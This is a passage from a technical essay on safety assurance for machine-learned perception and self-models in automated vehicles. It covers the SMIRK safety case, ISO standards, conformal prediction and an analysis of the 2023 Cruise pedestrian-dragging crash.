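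These rules can show that some outputs are wrong without a definition of "pedestrian". If the detector finds the woman in one image but not in its mirror image, at least one answer is a mistake. But the rules catch only impossible or inconsistent answers. A detector that never reported anybody would satisfy the height limit and every invariance above, and the rules would also miss the error if a network failed to detect a child in costume in both an image and its mirror image.

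A rule can also do harm if it relies on a wrong measurement. The software works out a person's height from their size in the image and their distance. Suppose a man 1.8 metres tall is 20 metres away, but the software puts him at 32 metres. It then calculates his height as 2.88 metres, and the nine-foot rule rejects a real pedestrian. A performer on stilts could break the rule even if every measurement were correct. It would be safer to treat a broken rule as a reason to slow down than as proof that nobody is there.

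### How the standards have responded

The four-step argument is close to the one in AMLAS, the University of York's method for learned components. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, combine a development process with templates for the matching parts of a safety case. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role in the system and which of the system's safety requirements apply to it.
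2. Turn these into safety requirements for the learned model.
3. Write requirements for the data, then collect the data and check them.
4. Train the model and test it on data that the developers hold back for this purpose.
5. Verify the model on separate data that had no influence on its training.
6. Install it in the system and test the two together.

As in York's guidance for whole vehicles, each stage produces part of the safety argument and can require the team to return to an earlier stage. AMLAS improves on the bare four-step argument mainly by requiring the developer to justify the targets and the data as well as report the score. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes AMLAS as guidance for offline supervised learning, in which developers train on labelled examples before release, so it doesn't fit a component that keeps learning on the road.

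ISO published a specification for cars, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI, and it covers functional insufficiencies as well as faults. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the component, manage their data sets through a defined lifecycle and support the result with an assurance argument. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, is broader and covers the design, verification and validation of whole automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4, so much of it concerns the rest of the system rather than the learned component.

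ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which applies to safety functions in any industry, sorts AI technology into three classes. In the first, developers can meet existing safety standards. In the second, they can't fully meet them but can identify additional methods that make up the difference. In the third, no adequate set of methods is known. A trained pedestrian detector most likely belongs in the second class. As a technical report, TR 5469 informs developers but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to turn the approach into requirements.

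These documents list the topics a developer's safety argument should cover, much as UL 4600 does for the whole vehicle. They do not define a pedestrian in terms of pixels or set an acceptable number of missed detections, and a general standard probably could not do either.

### SMIRK, a complete published case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so there are few full arguments to study. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system they built with Swedish industry partners, along with the code and 185 GB of data. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. It is also a Level 1 driver-assistance system, designed for a vehicle with a human driver.

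The developers kept the operational design domain as small as they could. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is always upright. When the radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, SMIRK passes the camera image to a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters, trained to detect pedestrians. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training data (out-of-distribution detection), and a set of rules rejects implausible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If the first network detects a pedestrian and both checks pass, the car brakes as hard as it can.

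SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It can therefore fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something else. The developers call the second failure ghost braking. They judged a missed pedestrian to be the more severe hazard but ghost braking to be harder to control. A driver can still brake for a person SMIRK has missed but can't undo a sudden stop.

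The developers derived six performance requirements and four robustness requirements from this. Engineers who had not built the network tested it on 208,884 verification images. The table gives the results for four performance requirements, with and without the check for unfamiliar images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
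| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also met the other two performance requirements, on speed and on locating people to within 50 cm. In the simulated drives, it braked at the first possible moment in all 25 basic scenarios with a pedestrian, and it never braked for a cube or a cone. It still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25, because the person started only 15 or 20 metres away. Braking was the correct response, so these collisions don't count against the learned component.

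Borg and colleagues conclude that the evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's small domain, but the bottom row of the table is a reason to hesitate. Their written requirement is that no more than 1% of sequences contain two or more misses, yet they compare the results with a limit of 3%. The complete system, at 2.3%, meets the 3% limit but fails the requirement.

That row also shows how strongly errors persist from one image to the next. Of the roughly 152,000 sequences, 201 contained two or more misses, compared with about three if the detector's misses had occurred at random.

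The developers scored groups separately and so found weaknesses that don't show in the averages. The detector alone missed a pedestrian in only 0.18% of all images within 50 metres. Among the 1,031 images in which the person was partly outside the frame, it missed 165, or 16%. The total number of misses within 50 metres was also 165, which suggests that nearly all the close misses were of people at the edge of the picture, where somebody stepping into the road close to the car would appear. The developers recorded the weakness in a log of known errors, but it did not count as a failure because the 7% limit applies only to the average.

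SMIRK needs its check for unfamiliar images, because without it the detector reports too many false pedestrians. But the check also rejected real people, and 92% of the misses it added were of men. The only man in the verification data was a construction worker, and the check raised the number of times he was missed from 54 to 2,600. The training data contained three adults in casual or business clothes, so the check probably treated his work clothes as unfamiliar. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it for the rest of the encounter, even if the first rejection was wrong. In the simulated drives, SMIRK braked for the construction worker in all four basic scenarios that included him, but four drives are too few to rule out an error that affects about 4% of his images.

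Ignoring an unfamiliar image is tolerable in SMIRK because a human is driving and can brake. A driverless vehicle with the same design would keep driving towards a worker its detector had already found if the image looked unfamiliar. A developer could reuse most of SMIRK's safety case for a robotaxi, but not the part that allows unfamiliar images to be ignored.

The targets and the data are also open to question. The 93% figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The developers checked that it worked in their simulator, but they did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries. In Sweden, people under 20 make up 23% of the population, 27% of those in pedestrian accidents and 12% of pedestrian deaths. The developers chose to make the data resemble the deaths, so children make up 12.5% of it, and they then added more women for fairness. These choices are defensible, but data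 resembling all pedestrian accidents would have included about twice as many children.

The simulator limited the data further. Its catalogue of people has no girls and no female road workers, and nothing appears in a scene unless someone puts it there. The training data therefore contained very few objects other than pedestrians, while a real street has thousands, including posters and mannequins. The developers had to add pictures of cylinders so that the network would learn to tell people from simple shapes.

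Even so, the case is valuable because outsiders can find these problems. It used 34 documents and data sets to argue for the safety of one detector on an empty road, which suggests how much work a case for city driving would take.

### One network from the camera to the brakes

SMIRK's safety case depends on the detector being a separate component with one function. Five of the six performance requirements concern whether or where the detector reports a person. An end-to-end network need not report people, so only the sixth requirement, on speed, would apply to it as written.

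In 2017, Salay and colleagues advised that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end driving. Under the standard, engineers divide software into small parts with clear functions so that people can understand and analyse a complex system piece by piece. An end-to-end network may develop something like a lane detector inside it, but nobody designed that structure, and retraining on slightly different data can rearrange it.

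Testing also becomes harder when a single network replaces a separate detector and planner. Suppose the detector has to cope with 100 kinds of people and the planner with 100 traffic situations. A team that can test the two separately has 200 cases to cover, but one that can test only the whole network may face 10,000 combinations. The example exaggerates the advantage of separate parts, because some failures appear only when the parts work together.

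Developers have since restored some of the structure. According to *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026), recent end-to-end designs increasingly produce detections, tracks and maps before making a driving decision, although all the components are still trained together. The paper also reports that a training penalty designed to make detection safer improved the safety of a whole end-to-end system. Testers can again apply requirements like SMIRK's to these intermediate outputs, but they still have to show that the driving decision depends on them.

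A newer type, the *vision-language-action model*, makes the problem larger. It takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language and produces driving actions, often with an explanation in words. The explanation isn't proof of what caused the action, though it may reassure a passenger. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that such models may perceive objects that don't exist or misread traffic, and so brake unnecessarily or fail to detect pedestrians. *VLM-CASE* (2026) reviews several ways of using vision-language models in driving, including designs in which the model drives the car itself, and finds that none has a safety guarantee built into its structure.

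Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, have made a start on safety cases for these models. They focus on the hazard, absent in SMIRK, that a passenger can tell the car to do something dangerous. They offer two reusable argument templates, one to show that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one to show that it accepts safe ones. The second matters because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. To find the safe instructions, they add a list of events that should go right to the usual hazard analysis, which covers only what can go wrong.

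Their example is SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives in a simulator using only a camera. They can't divide the network into parts with separate functions, so they divide the safety argument by situation. They consider nine situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing, and the safety case needs evidence about dangerous and safe instructions across them. This approach is sensible because a tester can give an instruction and watch what the car does without knowing how the network works.

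Yu and colleagues' safety case for SimLingo does not replace the missing specification. They recognise that whether an instruction is dangerous depends heavily on context. "Reverse" is safe on an empty drive but dangerous when a child is behind the car. To reject the instruction at the right moment, the car must first detect the child, and the safety case covers detection with the goal that SimLingo processes the camera's information properly. That goal is no more precise than "detect every pedestrian", and SimLingo has no separate detector on which to test it. Yu and colleagues leave inconsistent perception and the handling of uncertainty to future work.

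## What a machine's model of itself contains

A driverless car's self-model has to cover both the car's specifications and its current condition. Engineers can specify the car's width, the range of its steering and the position of every sensor, though they can't specify how a pedestrian looks to its camera. They can't know in advance when a lens will be muddy or a steering motor will be failing.

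### Self-perception, self-representation and self-awareness

*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) defines three terms that engineers had used loosely. One of these, *self-perception*, is the process of producing knowledge about the vehicle's internal state from data. The data can come from internal sensors, such as a brake-pressure gauge, or from outward-facing ones. For example, if a camera shows the car drifting sideways while its wheels point straight ahead, the steering may be faulty.

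*Self-representation* is the set of explicit internal models that store this knowledge and let the vehicle assess its own possible actions. It corresponds closely to the self-model. A system with both properties can be *self-aware*, meaning it can predict its actions and its future capabilities. This definition of self-awareness draws on NASA's work on aircraft.

None of these terms implies consciousness. A car is self-aware in this sense if its software records that the rear radar has failed, determines that lane changes are now unsafe and stops planning them. Nolte and colleagues explicitly set aside what psychologists mean by "the self".

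### The parts of a self-model

The table lists six kinds of information that a car's self-model needs, with an example of what can happen when each is wrong.

| Part | What it describes | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | The car's shape and the position of its sensors | An open door sticks out beyond the modelled width and hits a cyclist |
| Dynamics | How the car responds to steering and braking | A heavy load makes the stopping distance longer than predicted |
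| Position | Where the car is, which way it faces and how fast it moves | The car looks for a crossing ten metres too late |
| Component health | Which sensors, motors and computers work, and how well | A blocked radar reports an empty road |
| Present abilities | How well the car can now do tasks such as detecting people | The car drives too fast for what its cameras can detect |
| Operating limits | The conditions in which the car may drive at present | The car continues into fog |

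Nolte and colleagues divide the material differently. They add a model of the car's architecture, which records what runs on each computer and what depends on it. They also leave the operational design domain out of the self-representation, because it is the source of most of the design assumptions and not a property of the car. The car still has to estimate how close it is to the edge of that domain.

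Engineers can enter a car's wheelbase once, at the factory, but the car has to keep measuring its tyre grip and brake wear because they change. Nolte and colleagues mention a proposal by Philip Koopman and others that vehicles should occasionally perform manoeuvres solely to check their remaining capabilities. For example, a car might brake gently on an empty road to test how well its tyres grip.

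### How a dirty camera slows the car

In 2015, Reschka, Bagschik and colleagues showed how to connect the health of components to what the whole vehicle can do (*Ability and skill graphs for system modeling, online monitoring, and decision support*). They repeatedly break a driving task into smaller tasks, down to sensors and actuators, which produces a graph in which each node depends on the nodes below it.

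*Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) corrected a translation error in the 2015 paper, which had swapped the words "ability" and "skill". A *skill* is an activity the vehicle has to carry out, and an *ability* is how well it can currently carry out that activity. Engineers draw a skill graph during design, and the running vehicle turns it into an ability graph by attaching current values to it.

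The example in the 2015 paper is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. A simplified graph for stopping for a pedestrian might look like this:

- Stop for a pedestrian
  - Detect and track pedestrians
    - Camera
    - Estimate of the car's own motion
  - Plan a stop
  - Slow the car
    - Brakes
    - Tyre grip

Suppose the car reliably detects pedestrians 60 metres away when its camera is clean. It starts to brake half a second after detection and slows at 3 metres per second squared, so it needs about 39 metres to stop from 50 km/h. Then a lorry throws mud on the lens, and the detection range drops to 25 metres. The monitor lowers the value of the camera node, which lowers the values of "detect and track pedestrians" and, in turn, "stop for a pedestrian". The brakes work as well as before, but the car can no longer stop from 50 km/h within its detection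 range. The highest speed from which it can stop in 25 metres is about 39 km/h, so the planner slows the car to that speed, or lower to leave a margin.

If the car also has a lidar that detects pedestrians 45 metres away, it can stop in time from 50 km/h even with mud on the camera, though it no longer has a backup sensor. Reschka and colleagues mark such alternatives in the graph.

Deciding how to combine the values is harder. Nolte and colleagues (2017) give each input a weight and record what went into each combined value, so that the software doesn't count the same information twice. But a weighted average can mislead. If the brakes are one of five equally weighted inputs and fail completely, the car's score for ability to stop can still be 80%. When every input is necessary, the lowest value is a better guide.

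The values can also be hard to obtain. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) discusses a car approaching a pedestrian on a crosswalk. Its safety engineers would like to monitor the probability of missing a pedestrian, but the car can't measure this while driving because it has no record of the people it missed. Developers have to use indirect measures. They can run several networks on the same image and measure how much the outputs differ, or use the weather, the time of day and the car's speed, which all affect detection. The 25 metres in the example would therefore be an estimate. Schubert and colleagues mention that Zoox has a "robot monitor" to assess the overall health of its vehicles, but they know of no company that has published how it chooses what to measure.

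Some values are easier to derive. Nolte and colleagues (2017) worked on an unmanned lorry that follows road crews along the hard shoulder of German motorways at up to 10 km/h, to protect them from traffic. Their hazard analysis found 59 hazardous scenarios and led to 17 safety goals. One goal was to keep a safe distance from the lane marking on the left, beyond which is moving traffic. From this they derived a minimum distance of 0.28 metres, and then a limit of 0.28 metres on how far the steering controller may overshoot. The lorry can check both numbers as it drives, so an assessor can trace them back to the hazard, which is impossible for the inside of a pedestrian detector. (The two figures fit together only if the lorry plans to stay at least 0.56 metres from the marking.)

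### Limits that shrink when parts degrade

A muddy camera may require other restrictions besides a lower speed. In 2018 Colwell and colleagues proposed the *restricted operational domain*, the part of the operational design domain that remains given the vehicle's current faults. As Nolte and colleagues (2020) describe the design, health monitors send their results to a component that works out the current restrictions, and another component checks whether the vehicle is within them. A supervisor then selects an operating mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

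Suppose a taxi is designed for speeds up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather and light rain. With mud on the camera, its restricted domain might cover only speeds up to 39 km/h, in daylight, on dry roads. If it is already raining when the mud hits, the taxi is immediately outside its limits, even though its surroundings haven't changed. It then has to reach a minimal risk condition using the same muddy camera.

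Nolte and colleagues apply the same idea to single manoeuvres. The planner may choose only actions that both the surroundings and the car's own condition permit. In their example, a car with no view to its rear can drive straight across a junction but shouldn't brake hard, because it can't detect whether another vehicle is close behind. A second car has no view of one arm of the junction, so it may only stop.

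This rule fails if no action is in both sets. If a child runs in front of the first car, the car needs to brake hard, but its self-model rules that out. Nolte and colleagues assume that some permissible action generally exists. A planner also needs a ranking of which restrictions to break first. Here, the car should brake for the child and accept the risk from behind.

Because of cost and the physical limits of sensors, Nolte and colleagues doubt that developers will avoid these complications by installing enough duplicate parts that no single failure reduces what the car can do. Even a car with complete backups would need a model of its own shape and motion to predict whether it was about to leave its operational design domain. They accept that a car may also need a separate, fast-acting fallback, since choosing a different manoeuvre can take seconds and some faults need a faster response.

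### Robots that learn their own bodies

Engineers wrote the models described so far. Such a model describes the machine as it was built and becomes wrong when a leg breaks or a joint wears. Some researchers have therefore built robots that learn their own models.

*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that inferred its own structure by comparing its motor commands with its sensor readings. According to Scientific American, its software kept 15 competing self-models. If the robot tilted left after a movement, the software discarded the models that had not predicted this. Machine Design's *Self-aware robot adapts to injury* reports that the robot went through 15 rounds of testing and revision before it tried to travel. It then moved rather like an inchworm. After the researchers removed a leg, the robot built and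 tested new models and hobbled forward.

The number of tests matters because each is a physical movement. In a companion paper, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006) wrote that a robot learning to behave without an internal model needs at least hundreds of interactions with the real world. Bongard told Machine Design that nobody wants an injured robot thrashing around on Mars and damaging itself further.

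Later robots learned their shape from cameras. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, trained a model to predict whether a robot's body would occupy a given point in space when its joints were in a given position. A planner can use these predictions to keep the robot from hitting things. The model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace, or roughly a centimetre for a workspace one metre across. The robot could also use the model to detect, locate and recover from damage.

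That method needed cameras that measure depth. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) used ordinary two-dimensional images for motion planning and damage recovery. *Self-Modeling Robots by Photographing* (2024) modelled a real four-jointed arm from photographs taken with a smartphone and a small camera. Hu, Yu and Tan judged their model mainly by how closely its computer-generated images matched real ones. In one simulated test, they used the model to estimate a robot's joint angles from pictures. The images generated from those estimates matched the pictures, but one joint angle was wrong by about 4.5 degrees.

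*Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) compares two models of the same simulated arm that differed only in where they placed the joints' axes of motion. One took the axes from images and the other from measured positions of the arm's tip. The two scored almost the same on image quality, and changing the background from white to black reversed which scored higher. But the image-based model mispredicted the tip's position by 34.2 millimetres on average, compared with 2.5 millimetres for the other. A self-model can therefore look right and be internally consistent but still be wrong about where the robot will go, so engineers need an independent measurement to check it.

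With such measurements, a learned model can compete with a written one. On a real six-jointed arm, Chen and Tan's model predicted the tip's position with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated version of the standard model. But the arm did not reach targets more accurately with the learned model. On the 12 targets that it could reach with either model, the median miss was 6.0 millimetres with the learned model and 4.8 with the standard one, although the two used different software to calculate the joint angles.

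*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2026) describes a soft robotic wrist with six flexible plastic actuators and a self-model that estimates the forces on the wrist from how it has bent. The researchers cut actuators with scissors, melted them and glued some back together. For single actuators, relearning the model took 37 seconds and reduced the squared error by 87% on average. They then mounted the wrist on a robot arm that had to slide along a curved surface by touch. It stayed in contact for 85% of the path both before the damage and after damage and relearning. Without relearning, the damaged wrist lost contact early.

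The speed depends on preparation, because the model had already been trained on about six hours of data from intact and damaged actuators. Relearning also requires a force sensor or a known weight for comparison. A damaged car on a public road may have neither such a reference nor a safe place to experiment. It would have to drive badly before it could learn that its handling had changed, so it needs to predict the result of a manoeuvre before trying it.

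### Conformal prediction

Such a prediction is more useful with a reliable margin of error, and *conformal prediction* is a way to calculate one. Suppose a network predicts how far a car will stray from its planned path during a lane change. Engineers make nine test drives that were not used to train the network. For each drive, they record how many centimetres further the car strayed than the network predicted. In ascending order, the results are −3, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, where a negative number means the car strayed less than predicted.

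For the next drive, the network predicts 20 centimetres. The engineers add the largest of the nine errors, 8 centimetres, and get an upper bound of 28 centimetres. If the next drive takes place under the same conditions as the others, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all ten errors. The chance that it is the largest, and so exceeds 8 centimetres, is one in ten, so the bound holds with 90% probability. With 999 test drives, the engineers would add the 900th smallest error for the same probability.

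The engineers don't have to assume anything about the shape of the errors or the quality of the network, because a poor network gets a wider margin. But the guarantee depends on the next drive resembling the test drives, so nine drives on dry asphalt give no guarantee on ice. The 90% is also an average over all the sets of test drives the engineers might have made. Nine drives that happened to go well would give a bound that is too low, which is why real studies use far more.

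The guarantee is also an average over types of road. If 80% of drives are on straight roads and 20% are on bends, a bound that holds 95% of the time on straights and only 70% on bends still holds 90% of the time overall, a figure statisticians call *marginal coverage*. To get 90% on bends too, engineers can calculate a separate margin for each group, using only that group's test drives. As with pedestrians pushing bicycles, this protects only the groups that engineers have identified.

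### Can a damaged car hold its path?

*Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (Reuter, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a car with degraded steering and drive motors. The car is a simulation of MOBILE, a research vehicle that can steer, drive and brake each wheel separately. Because it has more actuators than it needs, its controller can often compensate when some weaken.

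Researchers simulated 15 manoeuvres on each of 222 stretches of Braunschweig's inner ring road, at 30 to 50 km/h. They ran every manoeuvre with an intact vehicle and with nine random combinations of damage, for a total of 33,300 runs. For each run they recorded the furthest the vehicle strayed sideways from its planned path. They capped this measurement at 0.675 metres because that is the space on either side of a 1.96-metre-wide vehicle in the middle of an average lane.

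The researchers trained a small neural network to use the road, the manoeuvre and the damage to predict an interval for this deviation. They then adjusted the intervals on 4,000 runs held out of training, aiming for 90% coverage. They adjusted them once for all roads together and once separately for gentler and sharper curves, divided at a radius of about 333 metres. The table shows how often the true deviation fell within the predicted interval in another 4,000 runs.

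| Test runs | One margin for all | Separate margins |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Gentler curves | 94.3% | 90.5% |
| Sharper curves | 84.8% | 90.8% |

With a single margin, the prediction failed in 15.2% of runs on sharper curves, nearly three times as often as on gentler ones. The overall failure rate did not show this difference. Using separate margins for sharper and gentler curves removed it. Not every failure is dangerous, since the vehicle may have strayed less than the interval allowed for.

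In an example, the vehicle approaches a parked car at 50 km/h on a straight road and has about 0.75 metres to spare on each side of its lane. It can stop or change lanes with varying sharpness. When the vehicle is intact, the predicted upper bound is at most 0.32 metres, so every lane change is acceptable. With heavy damage, the bound is 0.45 metres for the gentlest lane change and 0.87 metres for the sharpest. The planner therefore rejects the sharpest but can still use a gentler one. If it rejected them all, the vehicle would stop in its lane.

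Reuter and colleagues used only simulated data, and they stress that nobody can guarantee the predictor's validity on real roads without testing it there. The predictor does not cover situations unlike those in its data. It also predicts only how well the vehicle follows a path, so it can't detect a bad plan, a missed pedestrian or a wrong guess about what somebody will do. How much deviation is acceptable depends on the situation, since a pedestrian, unlike a parked car, may move.

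There are two more reasons to be cautious about the coverage figures. The researchers used the 4,000 final test runs both to choose among networks and to report coverage, which may make the figures look slightly better than they should. They also report coverage by curvature but not by amount of damage. The predictor could be right 90% of the time on both kinds of curve and still do worse for badly damaged vehicles, which need it most.

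### The safety argument

A self-model is meant to support a simple argument: the machine knows its limits and therefore acts within them. "Knows" here means only that the stored values are correct. The argument needs four premises:

1. The self-model covers every ability that the task depends on.
2. Its values are accurate and up to date.
3. The planner obeys them.
4. There is always a safe enough action within the limits.

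Developers can support the first premise with a hazard analysis and a skill graph, though both can leave something out. The third premise is the easiest to test because an engineer can enter a low value for the camera and see whether the car slows down. To support the fourth, developers have to show that the car can still stop somewhere acceptable after each combination of faults, including when its own restrictions conflict with what is happening on the road.

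The second premise is the hardest to support, because the values come from the machine whose condition is in doubt. Reuter and colleagues' network, for instance, depends on other software to diagnose the damage. If a wheel can use only 8% of its steering range but the diagnosis gives 60%, the network will calculate a margin for a less damaged car, and the planner may approve a lane change that the actual car can't make.

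## When the machine is wrong about itself

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it. Its software was wrong about which side of the car had hit her, whether the car was already in the outermost lane, and whether one of the car's sensors had failed.

Most of the public evidence comes from two documents published by Cruise (2024), an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Both firms were working for Cruise. Stanford CIS (2024) points out that the technical analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from both documents and judged the car more harshly than Exponent did.

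### The Cruise collision, step by step

The taxi and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light, with the taxi in the outer lane. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h without braking, carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the taxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

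The taxi's software tracked her correctly until the Nissan hit her, then repeatedly lost her. When she landed in its lane, the taxi was about 6.5 metres from where it would hit her 0.78 seconds later. The software commanded braking about half a second after she landed, because it detected something in the road. The taxi had slowed only from 31 to 30 km/h when it reached her. Exponent calculated that braking commanded the moment she landed would have avoided contact, though human drivers rarely react that fast.

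Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where on the car the impact occurred. If it had registered a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop. The software located the impact by checking where its tracked objects had been just beforehand. But the woman was so close that the car's body hid most of her from its lidar. Only her raised leg was visible, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and registered a side impact.

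The car was programmed to respond to a side impact by stopping in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane when it came to rest, 1.78 seconds after hitting her, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, and the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

The car stopped only because the pedestrian's body interfered with its wheels. The left rear wheel was on her leg. Its rotation no longer matched that of the other wheels, and a diagnostic wrongly reported a failed wheel-speed sensor, according to the Quinn Emanuel report, quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024). The software put the car into a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact, and the car stopped three seconds later.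 Without the false diagnosis, it might have gone on for up to 30 metres.

### Errors about the car and errors about the woman

The table separates the mistakes according to what the software was wrong about.

| Error | Wrong about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It did not consider that the Nissan might hit the woman | Others | The car kept accelerating alongside them |
| It lost track of her after the Nissan hit her | Others | It braked for an unidentified object, too late |
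| It registered a side impact | Itself, because it had misplaced her | It chose to pull over |
| It did not register that it was already in the outermost lane | Itself | It moved off again |
| It briefly detected her legs but did not track them | Others | It kept moving |
| It diagnosed a failed wheel-speed sensor | Itself | It stopped |

The side-impact error shows how closely the car's models of itself and others are connected. The software inferred the point of contact on the car's own body from its model of others, which was least accurate just before the impact. An independent measurement of where something had touched the bumper might have corrected the mistake.

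Better recognition of people might not have prevented the second movement. After a collision, Cruise's software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so Exponent concluded that the failure to classify her consistently did not contribute to that movement. Her recorded position did contribute, and a system that consistently labelled her a pedestrian but still placed her beside the car would have pulled over in the same way.

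Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman takes this as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies as well as broken parts. The car's monitoring of its components seems to have worked earlier that day. In the early morning, the car requested recalibration of its right front camera, and technicians cleaned the sensors and confirmed the calibration. But the car finally stopped because it wrongly detected a failure in itself.

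### What the recall changed

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* places the defect in the "Collision Detection Subsystem", which detects a collision and determines whether the car pulls over or stays where it is. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise filed the recall on 7 November 2023 for the software of 950 driverless vehicles. Cruise stated that a car with the new software would have remained stationary on 2 October.

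The recall therefore dealt with what the car does after a collision. Its description of the defect does not cover the failure to anticipate that the Nissan might hit the woman. It also does not specify whether the new software located impacts more accurately or stayed still more often. Staying still would be more robust, because the car would not need to know exactly where it had been hit, but it would also block traffic after harmless bumps. Cruise called the map error a contributing factor but not a leading cause, and said only that the update addressed "the underlying issues".

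NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had gone out of business and when none of its software was on public roads. Cruise is still the only source for the claim that the updated car would have stayed stationary.

Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath it, and that a brief wait for remote staff is justified. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact. One later described seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to design cars that cleared the lane quickly.

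### Does a machine that monitors its limits stop in time?

A machine with a good self-model can monitor its limits, but the argument that it will therefore stop before exceeding them depends on several assumptions that can fail. The argument works reasonably well when the fault is a radar that stops sending data.

A machine's model of itself has to include the relevant limit. Cruise's monitoring used five degraded states, ranging from a minor fault that could wait until the end of the shift to the total loss of the main driving system. All five described malfunctions, so none matched an intact car with a person trapped underneath, even though that situation was far outside the car's competence.

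The machine also has to detect that it is crossing the limit. A car may have a rule to slow down when its tyres have little grip, but it measures grip mainly by braking, steering or accelerating. If the road is dry except for a patch of ice in the shade of a bridge, the car gets its first clear evidence of low grip when its wheels are already on the ice.

A separately designed checker helps only if it does not depend on the same wrong information as the system it checks. Cruise's collision detector relied on the object tracking that had just lost the woman.

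Finally, stopping has to be safe, and it isn't if the car is on a railway crossing or blocks an ambulance. The Cruise car caused much of the harm while trying to reach a minimal risk condition, which, as Koopman notes, need not be the state with the lowest risk. A retired industry executive told Luu, who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, that companies treat pullover manoeuvres as "magic pixie dust". That is one anonymous opinion, but Cruise does seem to have designed its car on the assumption that leaving the lane was the cautious choice.

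### Why a network's confidence is weak evidence

A learned component usually outputs a confidence with each answer, and developers would like to use low confidence as a warning. The network first produces a raw score for each possible class. The usual formula then raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If there are only two classes and an object scores 4 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "signpost", the network outputs "pedestrian" with 98% confidence.

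That number is useful only if the network is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. If only 70% are correct, it is overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that modern networks were often overconfident and were worse calibrated than smaller, earlier ones. It also found a simple correction, dividing all the raw scores by one number chosen using held-out data. Dividing by 2 lowers the confidence in the example from 98% to 88%, but the answer stays the same because "pedestrian" still has the highest score.

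The correction is reliable only for inputs like the held-out data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested networks on increasingly distorted images and other unfamiliar data, and found that good calibration on ordinary test data did not ensure good calibration on the altered data. The formula makes this worse because it divides 100% among the classes the network was trained to recognise. If those are "pedestrian", "cyclist", "car" and "signpost", the network has to give a mattress lying in the road one of these labels, sometimes with high confidence.

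Developers can add a separate detector for out-of-distribution inputs, as SMIRK's developers did for their emergency braking system. Its training data normally contain only familiar inputs, since nobody can collect everything unfamiliar. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined what can be learned from such data in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*

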